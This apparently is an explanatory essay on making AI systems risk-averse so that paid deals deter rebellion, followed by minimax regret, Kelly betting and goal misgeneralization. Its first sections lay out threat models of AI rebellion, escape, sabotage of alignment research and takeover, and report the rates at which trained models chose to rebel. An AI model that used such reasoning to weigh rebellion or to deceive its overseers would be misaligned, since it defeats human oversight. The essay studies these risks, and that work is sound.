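In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026), an ICML workshop paper, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, including Thornley, tested whether caution learned at low stakes carries over to enormous ones. They trained Qwen3-8B on hypothetical choices with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on choices with prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. "Cooperate" was the option that a CARA agent with a = 0.01 would choose, usually a likely and moderate payoff. "Rebel" offered a much larger payoff with a lower probability.

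| Method | How it works | Cooperated at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model imitates worked examples | about 70% |
| Tie training | The same, with some questions whose best options are equally good | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimization | The model learns from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Activation steering | Researchers alter the model's internal activity as it answers | 39% |

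The effects also appeared in smaller and larger Qwen models and in Gemma and Llama models. In a separate test, a model trained to score answers rated risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives 99.6% of the time, but recognizing a good answer is easier than producing one.

These are large improvements from brief training, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models are not yet consistent enough to serve as a reliable failsafe. The best models still rebelled in about a third of cases. If an AI had a 70% chance of cooperating at each of ten independent opportunities, it would cooperate at all ten only about 3% of the time.

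A model could also score well without having learned CARA. In one medium-stakes question, the AI has $70,000 and must choose between two bets. One has a 14% chance of losing everything and an 86% chance of winning $28,000. The other has a 22% chance of losing everything and a 78% chance of winning $890,000. With a = 0.01, the prizes hardly matter at this scale, so a model could answer correctly just by picking the bet less likely to lose everything. Separate questions therefore check for too much caution by adding an option to "steal" a smaller sum with a higher probability.

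According to an earlier abstract of the same paper, the learned caution partly extended to computing time, lives saved and money belonging to a user. The proposal needs caution about computing time, since an AI could use that time for its own ends. Caution with a user's money is a side effect that could make the AI a worse adviser. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, found a similar side effect in 50 language models. Training them to be harmless, helpful and honest also made them more risk-averse, which affected their economic forecasts.

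Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried describing the desired character instead of giving examples of correct choices. They wrote short constitutions with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and put them in a teacher model's instructions. They then trained a copy of the model, without the constitution, to answer as the teacher would in 960 open-ended situations, none of which offered a menu of options with stated probabilities. They compared the results with three of Zhang and colleagues' training methods on two Qwen and two Gemma models.

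On Qwen, the character-trained models did best when the form of the question changed, for example when the model had to divide a budget freely or act through a software tool. Across four such changes, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, against 46–57% for models trained on worked choices. When there was no menu of options, the models trained on worked choices often fell back on their training format and put the whole budget into the gamble. But on Gemma, they did as well as the character-trained models or better. The Qwen figures also overstate how well character training typically does, because they come from the best of the models that Dhoot and colleagues trained on different constitutions.

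Character training had side effects. It made the larger Gemma model too cautious on every question that tested whether its risk aversion was the right strength, and it strengthened all four models' preference for immediate rewards. General knowledge scores hardly changed.

A more basic limitation is that the models were choosing among imaginary sums. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) told models that their bets would have consequences, such as a change in their computing hardware or direct steering of their behavior. This noticeably changed the choices of some models, including Opus 5 and Kimi, which became more cautious when they decided on behalf of AIs. It is unclear whether any model believed the stakes were real, so a model's answers about imaginary rebellions are uncertain evidence of what it would do with a real opportunity to rebel.

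### Where the deals could fail

Even a perfect CARA agent will rebel if it is more confident of winning than of being paid. An AI certain of receiving a salary with a present value of $800 would rebel only if it thought success more than 99.97% likely. If it thought the developers were only 95% likely to pay, the threshold would fall to about 95%, and a larger salary could not raise it above that. Developers therefore gain more from a record of keeping promises than from generous offers, and fake offers in safety tests could do lasting damage to their credibility.

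Thornley and MacAskill concede that deals would not restrain extremely powerful AIs. They hope to make deals with earlier AIs, which would have reason to fear that an apparent opportunity was a test. They also hope to pay these AIs for research that helps developers align later ones. In a forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley was unsure whether developers could make superintelligent AIs reliably risk-averse.

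A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether making AIs risk-averse would remove useful warning signs. A reckless AI might rebel too early and fail, alerting everyone to the danger, while a cautious one would wait until nobody could stop it. The reply was that an AI could provide compelling evidence of its misalignment in exchange for payment, without the damage a rebellion would cause. But paying for a confession would give even a well-behaved AI a reason to invent one. The paper's version avoids this by giving the AI money to spend freely and observing what it buys, though people might dismiss odd purchases more easily than a failed rebellion.

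Manipulation is a harder problem, because CARA utility is bounded above but not below. Outsiders would struggle to bribe such an AI. It would prefer a 51% chance of $394 from its developers to an offer of the whole universe that it thought was 50% likely to be honored. But it could be vulnerable to threats. Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones.

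In an online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley argued that developers could still outcompete someone who threatened the AI. Developers can watch the AI closely and stop its salary if it misbehaves, whereas an outsider may not be able to tell whether it has obeyed, and the threat may be a test. The AI should give in only if its obedience affects the outsider's behavior more than it affects the developers' ability to limit the harm from the threatened act. A critic replied that developers could do nothing to limit the harm from a sufficiently terrible act, so even an unlikely threat would work if refusal made the act slightly more probable. Thornley suggested rewarding AIs for reporting threats. Thornley also suggested that developers could make smaller threats of their own, but was unsure whether they would consider this ethical.

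The critic also pointed out that developers themselves threaten the AI's savings, through error or a change of politics. Over time, this danger might outweigh the single risk of an escape. Thornley answered that the AI would care mainly about its next $400, which it would soon earn at $10 a day and would put at risk by escaping. This answer is persuasive for an AI that spends its pay as it earns it. But direct calculation shows that an AI with $10,000 saved and a 1% chance of losing it all would give up as much as $9,540 to remove that risk. Developers would therefore do well not to let AIs accumulate savings.

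The last difficulty is that developers cannot yet reliably distinguish good research on AI alignment from bad, so a misaligned AI could submit work that looked sound but helped it take over later. Where developers can check the results, the payment can be very small. If a task would lower the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%, $1.99 is enough with a = 0.01, while a risk-neutral AI would require almost 2% of the universe.

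Thornley and MacAskill propose auditing parts of the work, having another AI criticize it, or delaying payment until developers can evaluate it. With the 51% promise and a five-year delay, the payment would have to be about $633. All these methods work only if the AI thinks good work is more likely to earn payment than bad work is to lead to either payment or a takeover. Suppose bad work has a 30% chance of leading to a takeover and, if it does not, a 30% chance of fooling the developers into paying. Good work must then have more than a 51% chance of earning payment. Risk aversion makes the takeover less tempting, but it does not stop an AI from preferring easy work that earns the same pay.

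The AI may also expect catastrophe whatever it advises, for example because developers are about to build a dangerous successor. Thornley considers a case in which honest advice leads to catastrophe 99% of the time and rebellion leads to it 50% of the time. A CARA agent could still prefer to give honest advice if it had at least a 49.5% chance of "banking" its pay, that is, achieving something it values that the catastrophe would not undo. Thornley thinks almost all goals allow banking. For example, an AI that wanted paperclips to exist in the year 3000 could launch some into space. Banking would not work for an AI whose only goal was to prevent the catastrophe.

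## Minimax regret when the odds are unknown

The AI in Thornley and MacAskill's examples can weigh a payment against a rebellion because it has a probability for each outcome. Developers choosing a policy may be able to list the conditions it could face, but they often don't know how likely each one is. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule for this situation in 1951.

### Savage's rule

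Regret is the shortfall of a policy's return from the best return that any available policy achieves in the same condition. If V(π, s) is the return of policy π in condition s, its regret there is

max over π′ of V(π′, s) − V(π, s)

Minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest regret over all conditions is smallest.

Suppose a warehouse robot can drive fast, drive carefully or stay parked. The table gives its return in each condition, with the regret in brackets:

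| Policy | Clear floor | Crowded floor | Power failure | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 (0) | 2 (4) | 0 (0) | 0 | 4 |
| Careful | 7 (3) | 6 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 | 3 |
| Parked | 1 (9) | 1 (5) | 0 (0) | 0 | 9 |

Maximin ranks the three equally because of the power failure, whereas minimax regret selects careful driving. Maximin does even worse if a parked robot scores one point more than a moving one in a power failure, for example by not dropping a parcel. It then selects parking, which scores 6 points less than careful driving on a clear floor and 5 points less on a crowded one.

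Maximin is also sensitive to scoring changes unrelated to behavior. If the designer adds 3 points to every policy's return in a power failure, the lowest returns become 2, 3 and 1, and maximin switches to careful driving. The regrets stay the same. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) list this stability, called bonus invariance, among the axioms for choice under ignorance and note that maximin violates it. Maximin and minimax regret agree if the best achievable return is the same in every condition, since regret is then a constant minus the return.

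Savage, who called maximin "ultrapessimistic," also objected that it can ignore evidence. In *Econometrics for Decision Making*, Manski (2019) gives the example of a planner using a clinical trial to choose between two treatments, where maximin disregards the trial results. When the trial groups are equal in size, minimax regret comes close to choosing the treatment with the better average outcome.

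A fleet of robots can reduce its largest regret further by splitting up. If a fraction f of the robots drive fast and the rest drive carefully, the average regret is 3(1 − f) on a clear floor and 4f on a crowded one. The two are equal at f = 3/7, which lowers the largest average regret from 3 to 1.7. Manski derives the same kind of split in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) for a planner who does not know which of two treatments is better. A planner who minimizes maximum regret gives each treatment to some of the patients, while one who uses maximin gives everyone the treatment with the higher guaranteed outcome. The split resembles diversified bet-hedging, but it does not require compounding.

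### Objections and replies

In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out that adding an option can change which of the others minimax regret selects, even if the new option is not chosen. Suppose the robot could also sprint, for a return of 12 on a clear floor and 0 otherwise. The best return on a clear floor is now 12, so the largest regret is 5 for careful driving, still 4 for fast driving, and 6 for sprinting. Adding sprinting therefore switches the choice from careful to fast driving. According to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), such reversals are very common.

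The economist Amartya Sen replied that consistency axioms of this kind are not a sound test of a decision rule unless context is considered. Manski argues that the reversals matter only if they reduce welfare, and observes that they never force the planner to accept a dominated option, meaning one for which some other option does at least as well in every condition and better in at least one. The economist Jörg Stoye showed that minimax regret satisfies a weaker axiom, under which a new option can change the choice among the old ones only if it beats all of them in some condition. Sprinting does so on a clear floor, so adding it as an option increases the regret of driving carefully there.

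That reply is convincing if sprinting is a real possibility, but less so if the developers would never allow it, because the return from a policy they have ruled out should not count as a missed opportunity. They should therefore remove forbidden policies before calculating regret. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) builds on Stoye's axioms to describe a version of minimax regret under which plans stay consistent as information arrives.

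Another objection is that minimax regret ignores how likely each condition is. If we leave power failures aside, fast driving has the higher expected return whenever the floor is crowded less than 43% of the time. Minimax regret selects careful driving even if the floor is crowded only one day in a thousand, and careful driving earns 3 points less than fast driving on each of the other 999 days.

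Savage's rule is for people who cannot defend a probability such as one in a thousand. Manski notes that statisticians have long disagreed about which probabilities to assume when they have no good basis for any, and that the assumption affects the decision. Someone with partial knowledge can use a hybrid rule that minimizes the largest average regret over a range of probabilities. If the developers know only that crowding occurs on 5% to 50% of days, careful driving has an average regret of up to 2.85 and fast driving has one of up to 2, so the robot should drive fast. Developers who have reliable frequencies have little reason to discard them.

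Because minimax regret ignores how often conditions occur, splitting "crowded floor" into ten kinds of crowd does not affect it if each policy's returns are the same for every kind. This is an advantage over treating all listed conditions as equally likely, where the split would give crowded floors more weight.

However, adding a new kind of condition can change which policy the rule selects. Suppose the list left out the night shift, when fast driving returns 12 and careful driving 7. Adding it gives careful driving a regret of 5, so the rule selects fast driving, however rare night shifts are. The list can't include conditions nobody has thought of, but Manski argues that it need not be arbitrary, because people can base it on plausible theory and available data. The average-case objective also needs a list, but a rare condition added by mistake barely affects an average, whereas it can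 determine a minimax-regret choice on its own.

Regret also depends on the scale of returns in each condition. If returns on a clear floor were ten times as large, careful driving would have a regret of 30 there and the robot would drive fast. Taking logarithms removes this dependence when returns multiply, because scaling all returns in a condition adds the same amount to every policy's log return.

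### The growth lost to wrong odds

Kelly's horse race shows what regret means on the logarithmic scale. The bettor's choices affect her growth rate only through Σ pᵢ log fᵢ, where pᵢ is horse i's chance of winning and fᵢ is the fraction of her wealth on it. Compared with a bettor who knows the odds and matches them, she therefore loses

Σ pᵢ log pᵢ − Σ pᵢ log fᵢ = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/fᵢ) = D(p‖f)

The loss is the Kullback-Leibler distance between the true odds and the bets, regardless of the payouts, as *Phase transitions in optimal strategies for betting* (2020) also finds. This loss is regret in Savage's sense if we take the growth rate as the return and the true odds as the condition. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits per race, and losing one bit means falling behind the informed bettor by a factor of two each race.

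Errors about rare events cause the largest losses. If a horse wins half its races and the bettor puts 49.1% on it in a two-horse race, she loses about 0.0002 bits. If it wins 1% of its races and she puts 0.1% on it, the error is still 0.9 percentage points, but she loses 0.02 bits, almost 90 times as much. If she puts nothing on it, her loss is infinite, because she is ruined when it wins.

Minimax regret minimizes the largest loss in growth from not knowing the odds, which can lead to a very different bet from maximin, which maximizes the lowest growth rate. Suppose a coin lands heads with some fixed but unknown probability between 50% and 90%, and bets pay even money. Maximin stakes nothing, because any stake loses money in the long run if the coin is fair. Minimax regret stakes 43% of wealth on heads, and its growth is at most 0.15 bits per toss below what a bettor who knew the probability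 could achieve. *Optimal e-values for testing the mean of a bounded random variable* (2026) reports the same contrast in statistical tests that work like bets against a hypothesis. Maximizing worst-case growth led to the trivial bet, which never gains anything, while measuring growth relative to the best achievable led to useful bets.

But low regret does not guarantee safety. If the coin turns out to be fair, the player who stakes 43% loses about 10% of her wealth per toss. The rule selects this stake because a smaller one would miss a similar amount of growth, relative to the best bettor, on a 90% coin.

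### Two possible worlds

Now suppose a race has two horses and there are two possible worlds. In world A, horse A wins 90% of races, and in world B, horse B does. The table shows how much growth several bets lose in each world and, in brackets, how fast wealth changes per race if both horses pay even money:

| Fraction on horse A | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.892 | 0.0005 bits (+44%) | 2.44 bits (−73%) |
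| 0.8 | 0.05 bits (+39%) | 1.65 bits (−54%) |
| 0.65 | 0.24 bits (+22%) | 0.96 bits (−26%) |
| 0.5 | 0.53 bits (0%) | 0.53 bits (0%) |

A bettor who is 99% sure of world A thinks horse A has a 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 89.2% chance of winning the next race. If she bets accordingly to maximize her expected growth, her bet is almost perfect in world A, but in world B she loses nearly three-quarters of her wealth in a typical race.

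She put 10.8% of her money on horse B, almost entirely as a hedge against the one race in ten that horse A loses in world A. Her doubt about which world she is in added only 0.8 percentage points. Maximizing growth protects her against variation in proportion to the probability she assigns it, and it gives little protection if her probabilities are badly wrong. Any Kelly bet tolerates small errors in the odds, but world B is far outside that margin.

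The even bet minimizes the largest loss, because moving money toward either horse increases the loss in the world where the other one usually wins. But at even money it never changes the bettor's wealth, so she gains nothing from one horse being a strong favorite. The confident bettor expects to lose only 0.025 bits per race, against 0.53 for the even bet, and her bet has the lower expected loss as long as the probability of world B is below about 22%. The case for the even bet therefore depends on how far she trusts her 99% confidence in world A. An intermediate bet may be more attractive than either. For example, putting 80% on horse A loses 0.05 bits per race in world A but reduces the confident bettor's loss in world B by about a third.

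### Why the worst loss is a channel capacity

The figure of 0.53 bits has appeared before in another form. A private wire that is right nine times out of ten carries that much information about each result. This is no coincidence. Give each world j a weight wⱼ, let pⱼ be its odds, and let p̄ be the weighted average of the odds. For any bet f, the average loss is

Σ wⱼ D(pⱼ‖f) = Σ wⱼ D(pⱼ‖p̄) + D(p̄‖f)

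The first term on the right is the mutual information between the world and the result of the race, which measures how much one can learn from the result about which world it came from. The second term is never negative and is zero when f = p̄. The largest loss is at least as big as the average loss, so for any choice of weights, every bet's largest loss is at least the mutual information.

The largest mutual information that any choice of weights can give is the capacity of a channel in which the sender chooses the world and the receiver sees only the result. With the weights that reach this maximum, betting p̄ loses exactly the capacity in every world that has positive weight, and at most that much in any other. The smallest possible worst loss therefore equals the capacity. This is the redundancy-capacity theorem, which *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) credits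 to Robert Gallager and Boris Ryabko. In the example, equal weights maximize the mutual information, p̄ is the even bet, and the capacity is 0.53 bits.

The theorem makes minimax regret seem less opposed to probabilistic reasoning, because the minimax-regret bettor acts exactly like someone who maximizes expected growth under a particular set of probabilities. *Coding on countably infinite alphabets* (2008) calls these probabilities the least favorable prior. They depend on how easily the worlds can be told apart, not on how likely the worlds are.

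The theorem also shows that ignorance of the odds does the most harm when the possible worlds call for very different bets. If the worlds all have similar odds, a race reveals little about which one is real, the capacity is small, and one bet does well in all of them. *Minimax Filtering via Relations between Information and Estimation* (2013) describes a stronger version of the theorem, due to Neri Merhav and Meir Feder, in which no strategy can do much better than the minimax one except in a small share of worlds, measured by the least favorable weights. That version is informative only when the capacity is large, so it adds nothing for a single race between two horses.

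### Learning the odds while betting

So far the bettor has placed the same bet in every race, but she can soon tell from the results which world she is in. Suppose she divides her money equally between two assistants, one who bets as if in world A and one who bets as if in world B, and never moves money between them. In either world, one assistant bets perfectly with half the money, so her total wealth is always at least half of what an informed bettor would have. She therefore loses at most one bit in total, however many races there are. If she gives 99% to the first assistant, she can fall behind by a factor of 100 in world B, or 6.6 bits in total. Betting 89.2% on horse A in every race would lose her an average total of 244 bits over 100 races in that world.

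The information theorist Thomas Cover extended this idea to investors who cannot list the possible worlds. His universal portfolio divides the money among all possible fixed allocations and lets each share grow on its own. In a series of two-horse races with an equal division, if horse A has won k of the first n races, the bettor bets (k + 1)/(n + 2) of her wealth on A in the next race. Her final wealth is at least 1/(n + 1) of what the best fixed bet, chosen after seeing all the results, would have earned. After 1,000 races the shortfall is at most 10 bits, or 0.01 bits per race.

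This guarantee holds for every sequence of results and requires no assumption about the odds. *Minimax Rényi Redundancy* (2017) calls this kind of comparison on the worst sequence "minimax regret" and the average loss D(p‖f) "redundancy". *Adaptive Strategies in Kelly's Horse Races Model* (Despons, Peliti and Lacoste, 2022) connects the universal portfolio to a gambler who uses Bayesian inference to update her estimate of the odds after every race.

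Learning requires a policy to change in response to results and to survive its losses along the way. Deployed policies may not meet these requirements. A policy that developers never update is like the bettor who keeps the same bet. If a million copies meet a new condition on the same day, they all act on it for the first time before any has learned from it.

### Organisms that do not know the odds

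Cohen's seeds have the right germination fraction only if selection has already fitted it to the frequency of good years. Under stable conditions, selection can do this without any individual learning. *Evolutionary learning of microbial populations in partially predictable environments* (2025) models microbes that prepare for the conditions that may follow the current ones. Their preparations evolve toward the probabilities of those changes, through a process mathematically equivalent to statistical learning.

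Lineages adapted to one set of odds can die out when the odds change. In some of Haaland and Botero's simulations, birds nested on the ground and raised many clutches in a lifetime. Higher floods did not harm them, since floods already destroyed every ground nest they reached. But when floods became more frequent or widespread, selection began to favor high nests, and small mutations accumulated too slowly to prevent extinction.

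*Playing it safe* (Fleig and Balasubramanian, 2023) studies organisms that must estimate the odds from short experience. Each bacterium in the model is either a type that grows but dies on contact with an antibiotic, or a resistant type that does not grow. The population remembers the last five states of its environment and sets the proportion of each type accordingly. If the proportions exactly match the remembered frequencies, the population has no resistant cells after five periods without antibiotic, and the next dose wipes it out. Other populations bias their estimate toward one half. Under Cover's rule, for example, one cell in seven would still be resistant after the same five periods.

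In Fleig and Balasubramanian's simulation with a single antibiotic episode, the most strongly biased population lost the fewest cells and recovered fastest, but a moderately biased one later overtook it. A population that always splits evenly survives but cannot grow in the long run, like the bettor who backs both horses equally. They conclude that the best degree of caution depends on the environment and on how long the population must last. Their result comes from a toy model, so it shows why bacteria might benefit from such a bias, but not that they have one.

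Microbes may also face odds that change. Katz and Springer (2016), in *Probabilistic adaptation in changing microbial environments*, simulated cells whose supply of two sugars followed a pattern that changed without warning. Cells that continually inferred the current pattern generally grew faster than cells following simpler rules.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, apply the same mathematics to AI agents that developers copy or discard according to their behavior. In each generation, the environment rewards either completing a task or following a rule of conduct, and only copies that took the rewarded action reproduce. If the environment rewards the task 80% of the time, the lineage grows fastest when 80% of copies pursue the task. Any other division slows growth by the Kullback-Leibler distance between the environment's odds and that division. A test environment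 that rewards only task completion favors agents that always pursue the task, but a lineage of such agents dies out the first time the deployment environment rewards following the rule. If 1% of its copies had followed the rule, the lineage would have survived, but at those 80% odds it would have grown 0.62 bits per generation more slowly than with the best division.

Since designers seldom know these frequencies in advance, Brennan and colleagues consider agents that learn them by counting rewards. Later rewards can reverse this learning. Suppose an agent has seen the environment reward conduct 90 times and the task 10 times. Another 80 rewards for the task alone would bring its estimate to one half, and an agent with twice as much experience would need 160. An agent that remembered only the last 20 rewards would reach one half within 10. Later rewards do not weaken a built-in prohibition,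 which can also prevent a violation that would end a deployment. But the prohibition cannot adapt if the designers were wrong about what the environment would reward, and a lineage that never takes an action dies out the first time survival depends on that action.

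## Goal misgeneralization under average-case and minimax-regret training

Minimax regret gives rare conditions as much influence as common ones. This can be a drawback, but it may help when a policy has learned the wrong goal, because the situations that would reveal the mistake are often rare in training.

### The mouse and the cheese

Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a simulated mouse that earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese is in the top left corner in nearly all the training mazes, so a mouse that always goes to the corner does as well in those mazes as one that always goes to the cheese. Suppose the cheese is worth 1 and is somewhere else in one training maze in a thousand. The cheese-seeking mouse earns 1 on average, and the corner-seeking mouse earns 0.999 if it never finds the cheese in the exceptional mazes. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average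 could produce either mouse. If the cheese is away from the corner in nine out of ten mazes after deployment, the corner-seeker's average falls to 0.1.

Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to teach general skills, and some proxy goal must correlate with the reward during training but not afterward. Most realistic tasks meet both conditions, so the goal a network ends up with depends largely on which goals are easiest to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to favor proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that provide more frequent feedback. For example, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but people mostly pursue proxies such as food and love.

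It is hard to predict which proxy a network will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that it had learned the color rather than the shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than color in a different set of mazes. A network may also have more than one goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a mouse that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese near one corner. In some new mazes the mouse ignored the cheese and went to that corner, but in others it went to the cheese.

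### When a level exposes the proxy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify levels by whether they can reveal that a policy is pursuing a proxy goal instead of the intended one. A level does not expose the proxy goal if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. This is true of mazes with the cheese in the corner, and of mazes where walls completely block off the cheese, since every policy then gets zero return for the intended goal. A level exposes the proxy goal if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than an amount C short of the best return for the intended goal.

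A share q of training levels expose the proxy goal, as do a larger share β of deployment levels. The worrying case is when q is near zero and β is near one. The designer doesn't need to know what the proxy goal is or which levels expose it, but must be able to train the policy in those levels once the algorithm finds them.

### The two theorems

The first theorem concerns the average-case objective. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and the optimization tolerance ε is how far below the best average return the trained policy may fall. If q is at most ε, some policy within this tolerance pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best return there.

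The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy goal in every level and loses more than C in levels that expose the proxy. It loses at most 1 in those levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss in training is at most q, which is within the tolerance.

The theorem shows that such a policy is acceptable under the average-case objective, but not that training will find it. It also doesn't cover the case where q is larger than ε, but a short calculation does. If the average loss over all training levels is at most ε, the average loss over the exposing levels is at most ε/q. With ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.1 if a tenth of levels expose the proxy, and 1, which gives no protection, if only a hundredth do.

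The second theorem concerns minimax regret. If a policy's largest expected regret is within ε of the smallest possible, then its expected return in deployment is within ε of the best, whatever q and β are. The proof assumes that the policy can see which level it is in. A single policy can then behave optimally in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in each level, and so also on average over any mixture of levels. The corner-seeking mouse doesn't meet the theorem's condition because its regret is about 1 in levels where the cheese is off its path to the corner.

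Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best return under every possible deployment distribution is near-optimal for minimax regret.

The same ε is a much stricter standard in the second theorem than in the first. With a million equally likely levels, an average-case learner would have to bring its average loss down to 10⁻⁸ to guarantee that no level has a loss above 0.01. The second theorem assumes that training has already met a standard of this kind, so its practical value depends on whether an algorithm can find the levels where a policy does worst. If the search can underestimate the largest regret by up to δ, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + δ.

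### Algorithms that search for regret

Regret-based environment design tries to do this search during training. Dennis and colleagues introduced it with PAIRED, an algorithm that trains three networks together. One builds levels, and the other two, the protagonist and the antagonist, attempt them. PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. It trains the level builder and the antagonist to maximize this difference and the protagonist to minimize it.

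The level builder gets a high reward for a maze that only the antagonist can solve, and none for an unsolvable maze, because both agents fail. As the protagonist improves, the builder has to make harder mazes, so the difficulty rises gradually. If the three networks reach an equilibrium in which none can gain by changing, the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy, but training isn't guaranteed to get there. The regret estimate also depends on the antagonist. If both agents had learned to go to the corner, they would both miss the cheese and the estimated regret would be zero.

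Prioritized level replay generates levels at random instead of using a level builder. It estimates the policy's regret in each level and stores those with the highest estimates for further training. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) proves that this method also leads to a minimax-regret policy at equilibrium, provided that the policy learns only from the stored levels and uses new ones only to estimate regret. If a share 1 − p of its training comes from random levels instead, its worst-case regret can exceed the minimum by up to 2(1 − p) times the range of possible returns. When half of the training is on random levels, this bound equals the whole range and so guarantees nothing. In the paper's experiments, training only on stored levels also gave better results, even though the policy learned from less data.

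However, random generation rarely produces intricate levels, and does so even less often as the number of possible levels grows. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds a step that resembles mutation. Its algorithm, ACCEL, makes small random changes to stored levels, such as adding or removing a wall, and keeps the altered levels that have high estimated regret. This works if small changes to a level usually change its regret only slightly. ACCEL's agents solved nearly all of a set of unfamiliar mazes designed by people, while agents trained with prioritized level replay solved fewer than 80%.

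### Estimating regret

Calculating exact regret requires the best return any policy could achieve in a level, which is seldom known. One common substitute, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which an agent did better than it had predicted. Jiang and colleagues note that this estimate is biased because it depends on the agent's current policy, which may be poor. Another substitute, maximum Monte Carlo, subtracts the return the agent now predicts from the highest return it has ever achieved in the level.

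Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimate regret with a method similar to the second, subtracting the current average return from the highest return so far. If the mouse has never reached the cheese in a maze, both numbers are zero, and the maze appears to have no regret. The estimate can therefore reveal a wrong goal only if the mouse reached the cheese in some earlier attempt, even by accident.

Researchers have also sought better estimates of regret. *TRACED* (2025) starts from positive value loss and adds a learned model's error in predicting what happens next in the level. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels and that their new one does better. They combined it with a level generator that receives more frequent feedback, and its advantage over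 earlier methods grew with the size of the environment.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) favors levels that the agent solves only some of the time, instead of using regret. This is a sensible way to teach skills, but it could miss a proxy goal. If a mouse has learned to seek the corner and never reaches the cheese in a maze where the cheese is elsewhere, its success rate there is zero, so the method would not favor that maze.

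### Three grid-world experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested average-case training, prioritized level replay and ACCEL in three games where a mouse moves around a 13-by-13 grid. In the first, the mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and reaching either object ends the game. In the third, the mouse earns a point for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. Keys are scarce in ordinary training levels, so the mouse loses little by collecting them early. But a mouse that has learned to pursue keys for their own sake will waste time when keys are plentiful.

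They varied q from 0.00001 to 0.1, included 0 and 1 for comparison, and then tested every policy on exposing levels:

| Game | Ordinary levels | Exposing levels | Share q that average-case training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

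At smaller shares, the average-case policies still did well on ordinary levels. They earned little reward on exposing levels but continued to reach the corner or the dish, or to gather keys, so they had kept their skills and were pursuing the proxy.

Regret-based training generally worked with a smaller share of levels that exposed the proxy than average-case training did. In the corner game, every regret-based version learned the right goal when 1% of levels exposed the proxy, and some did so with fewer. The games are simple enough that the researchers could also run each algorithm with exact regret. ACCEL with exact regret learned the right goal in all three games at every positive share they tested. The other versions each failed below some share because they had rarely found the levels they needed to replay.

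The published settings suggest that ACCEL needed very few new levels that expose the proxy. If each of the 256 parallel simulations receives a new level in each batch, a run of 200 million training steps generates about 1.6 million new levels. At the lowest share, only about 16 of these would expose the proxy. Prioritized level replay generates about twice as many new levels, but it can only keep the exposing ones it finds, whereas ACCEL makes more of them by editing copies.

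Regret-based runs took almost twice as long because scoring levels requires extra simulation, so average-case training might catch up if given the same computing time. In the dish game, longer average-case training did help when one level in a thousand exposed the proxy. When fewer levels did, average-case training still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

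Another test in the dish game shows why the first theorem cannot predict when average-case training will fail. The mouse's input normally represented the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues represented each position once, even average-case training became fairly resistant to the proxy goal at low shares. The change made the dish less prominent to the network but left q and the reward the same. Regret-based methods depended much less on how many times the dish's position was represented.

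### Where estimated regret failed

The keys-and-chests game produced the clearest failure. With estimated rather than exact regret, ACCEL did worse on exposing levels than average-case training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to how the algorithm estimates regret. Chests are rare in exposing levels, so the mouse is unlikely to open many by chance, and its best return so far underestimates what is possible. Suppose that three chests can be opened in either kind of level, and ignore the cost of delay. In an exposing level, the mouse currently opens one chest and has never opened more, so its estimated regret is 0 although its true regret is 2. In an ordinary level, it currently opens two and once opened three, so its estimated and true regret are both 1. The algorithm will therefore choose the ordinary level for further training.

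Editing appears to have made the error worse. ACCEL filled its store with variants of levels whose regret it had overestimated relative to levels that expose the misgeneralization, so the policy had fewer chances to learn that surplus keys are useless. The flexibility of editing, which helps ACCEL when regret is exact, can hurt when the estimate is biased.

### What the method takes for granted

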